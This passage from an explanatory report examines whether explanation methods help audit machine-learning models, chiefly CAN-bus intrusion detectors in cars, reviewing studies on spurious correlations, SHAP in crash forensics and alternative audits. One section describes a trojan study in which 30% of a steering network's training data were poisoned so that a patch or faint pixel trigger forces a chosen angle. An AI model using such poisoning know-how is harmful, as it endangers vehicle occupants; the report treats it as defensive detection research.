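| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

The improvement is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the pictures for longer without explanations. The flaw was also easy to recognise once LIME highlighted it, because snow is clearly not part of a wolf. Twelve students had thought of snow before they saw the explanations, probably because of the two wrong predictions.

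Julius Adebayo and colleagues got a much less encouraging result in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They planted several kinds of flaw in image classifiers, including randomly assigned training labels, a misleading background and a partly scrambled network. In tests without people, the explanation methods could reveal a misleading background, but some produced nearly the same picture after the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers. The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each person saw predictions with attributions and decided whether to recommend the model. They mostly failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied instead on whether the predictions looked right.

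The background test was also easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew which flaw to look for. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and colleagues, tested whether explanations can reveal flaws that the auditor doesn't know about. The team trained models on X-rays and dog pictures in which a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background gave away the answer. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag will mostly examine pictures without one, so the team measured whether a flawed model's explanations for ordinary pictures differed from those of a sound model. They found the explanation methods ineffective at detecting unknown flaws, especially the blur, which has no clear outline to highlight. Some attributions also wrongly suggested that a sound model relied on the planted mark.

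CAN detectors with named inputs may be easier to audit. Every snapshot of the car includes a value for coolant temperature, so an attribution can highlight it even when the engine is cold, whereas it can't highlight a missing text tag. An engineer would also notice the word "coolant" more readily than a slight blur. But a detector that works on raw bytes lacks this advantage, and a mark such as "the car is parked" may be spread over dozens of signals, none of which looks suspicious alone.

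Tian and Wang's work on message floods filled with zeros suggests that knowledgeable engineers can use explanations to find a shortcut in a CAN detector. However, nobody tried to find the shortcut without explanations, and simply counting the values in the attack messages would also have revealed the zeros.

### Hidden triggers in a steering network

In *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning Models for Traffic Forecasting*, a university report funded by the US Department of Transportation, Mahmoud and Isaac (2025) used a program, rather than a person, to read explanations. They were looking for a trojan, a flaw that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Their model steers a car from camera images and was trained on a set of 33,808 frames. They tampered with 30% of the training data so that the model would steer at an angle the attacker chose whenever the trigger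 appeared.

One trigger was a square patch in a fixed place, such as the upper-left corner of the image. The other was a pixel change too faint for people to see. The patch worked 88% of the time and the faint change 92%.

Mahmoud and Isaac then produced maps of what had influenced the steering. Grad-CAM highlights influential regions of the image, while Concept Relevance Propagation traces the output back to patterns the network has learned. A second neural network learned to classify the maps as clean or triggered. The table compares its F1 scores with those of two existing methods that look for unusual activity inside a network.

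| Method | Visible patch | Faint change |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM maps | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Concept Relevance Propagation maps | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| Activation Subset Scanning | 0.864 | 0.688 |
| Artificial Brain Stimulation | 0.815 | 0.524 |

According to the report, the approach needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. But the second network learned from labelled maps of the same types of trigger it later had to find, and an auditor looking for an unknown trojan has no such examples. A fairer test would be to train the network on patches and then check whether it can find the faint change.

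The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of training the second network on the camera images instead of the maps. A bright patch that always appears in the same corner should be easy to find without the maps, so it isn't clear how much they contributed. The second network might also have learned a shortcut, such as "heat in the upper-left corner", and because it is a black box too, an engineer would have to audit it to find out.

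### Cause and intent after an incident

Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway and the car behind hits it. The log contains an alert, raised two seconds earlier, about an implausible speed message. An investigator computes SHAP values and finds that the speed value contributed most of the anomaly score.

This shows only that, given the stored messages, that version of the detector and a particular set of reference data, the reported speed raised the score more than any other input. The investigator could use this to check whether the alert came from a known defect, such as a memorised value.

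The attribution describes only how the inputs relate to the score, so it doesn't show who sent the message, whether the brake unit used the false speed, or whether the braking caused the collision. The control units' memory and a crash reconstruction might show these things. Proving intent takes evidence about a person, such as an attack program on their laptop.

Even the choice between an attack and a broken sensor lies outside what SHAP can settle. If $x$ stands for the recorded messages, Bayes' rule gives

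$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{fault}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{attack})}{P(x\mid \text{fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{fault})}.$$

Suppose this pattern of messages occurs in 90% of attacks and 9% of sensor faults, but faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks. The odds of an attack versus a fault are then 10 × 1/1,000 = 1/100, so a fault is still 100 times as likely. The SHAP values depend only on $x$, the detector and the reference data, so they add nothing to this calculation for an investigator who already has $x$. They may still help the investigator notice a feature of $x$ that deserves attention.

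Vela and Pellicer separate the original recorded messages from analytical products derived from them, such as SHAP values. An investigator can recompute the SHAP values from the messages, the detector and the reference data, but can't recover the messages from the SHAP values. A manufacturer with limited storage should therefore keep the messages.

Vela and Pellicer trained their detector on synthetic data to avoid using original evidence for training. It scored 0.96 on real data, while a detector trained on real data scored 0.97. The SHAP explanations for real and synthetic attacks also agreed, which they take as confirmation that the synthetic data preserve the attacks' distinctive patterns. But their generator learned from CIC-IDS2017, so it could have copied that dataset's faults along with the attacks. If the detector relies on those faults to recognize attacks, a court might receive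 an explanation that is fully reproducible but describes faults in the dataset rather than signs of an attack.

### Other ways to audit a detector

People with weeks to spend don't have to choose between explanations and other checks, but each check takes time and finds different errors.

| Means of audit | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Inputs that deserve a closer look | Flaws that look reasonable or that nobody recognises |
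| Held-out attacks | Whether the detector catches kinds of attack absent from its training | Attacks that nobody thinks to stage |
| Tests on other vehicles | Dependence on one car's traffic | Weaknesses that appear only in untested cars |
| Logged raw data | Wrong labels, copied messages and earlier misses | Anything the car didn't record |
| Readable rules alongside | Cases where the rules and the detector disagree | Errors that both make |

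The most direct test for shortcuts is to hold out one kind of attack when tuning the detector, then check whether the detector catches it. Real attack data are scarce because staging attacks on vehicles raises safety, cost and ethical problems. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) explains these problems from the experience of the truck maker Scania and describes a program that generates CAN logs of floods, random messages, forgeries, silenced units and replays, with adjustable intensity. The forged values in CICIoV2024 never change, and engineers could use such a program to vary them. They should also check some results against attacks on a real vehicle, since generated data can contain artifacts of their own.

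An audit also needs to vary the attacker's abilities. Serag and colleagues found that some CAN defences appear effective only because their designers assumed a weak attacker. The weakest of the three attackers in their study can send only complete, well-formed messages when the bus is free. A stronger one controls the chip that handles the bus and can interfere with a message halfway through transmission. This used to require physical access, but researchers have since done it remotely on many ordinary control units. A detector that passes every test against the weakest attacker may not receive the data it needs to detect the stronger one.

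Raw logs help auditors check whether a test was labeled correctly. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data & Introduction of the ROAD Dataset* (2020) examined a well-known set of recordings from a Kia Soul. According to the recordings' documentation, the attack with random messages starts after about 250 seconds, but the original paper shows an injected message after 0.16 seconds. Anyone who trusted the documentation would count correct alerts before the 250-second mark as false alarms. Storage needn't be a great obstacle. At 2,000 messages a second and about 20 bytes each, including a timestamp, a minute of CAN traffic takes up 2.4 megabytes. A car that saves traffic only around alerts will keep no record of the anomalies its detector missed, so it should also save the minutes before a crash and some random samples.

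Simple, readable rules can run next to an opaque detector and cover some of its gaps. The three detectors in the table of attacks scored at most 13.5% on attacks that silence control units. If a message normally arrives every 10 milliseconds, a rule that raises an alert after 50 milliseconds of silence should catch most of these attacks, and engineers can read the true reason for the alert from the rule. Koltai and colleagues similarly recommend combining simple detectors that cover different attacks.

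The rules also help an engineer decide which of the opaque detector's alerts to study. If a rule and the detector flag the same message, the rule already gives a reason that the engineer can check. If only the detector flags it, the alert is either false or caused by an attack that the rules can't catch, and computing an explanation is more likely to be worth the time.
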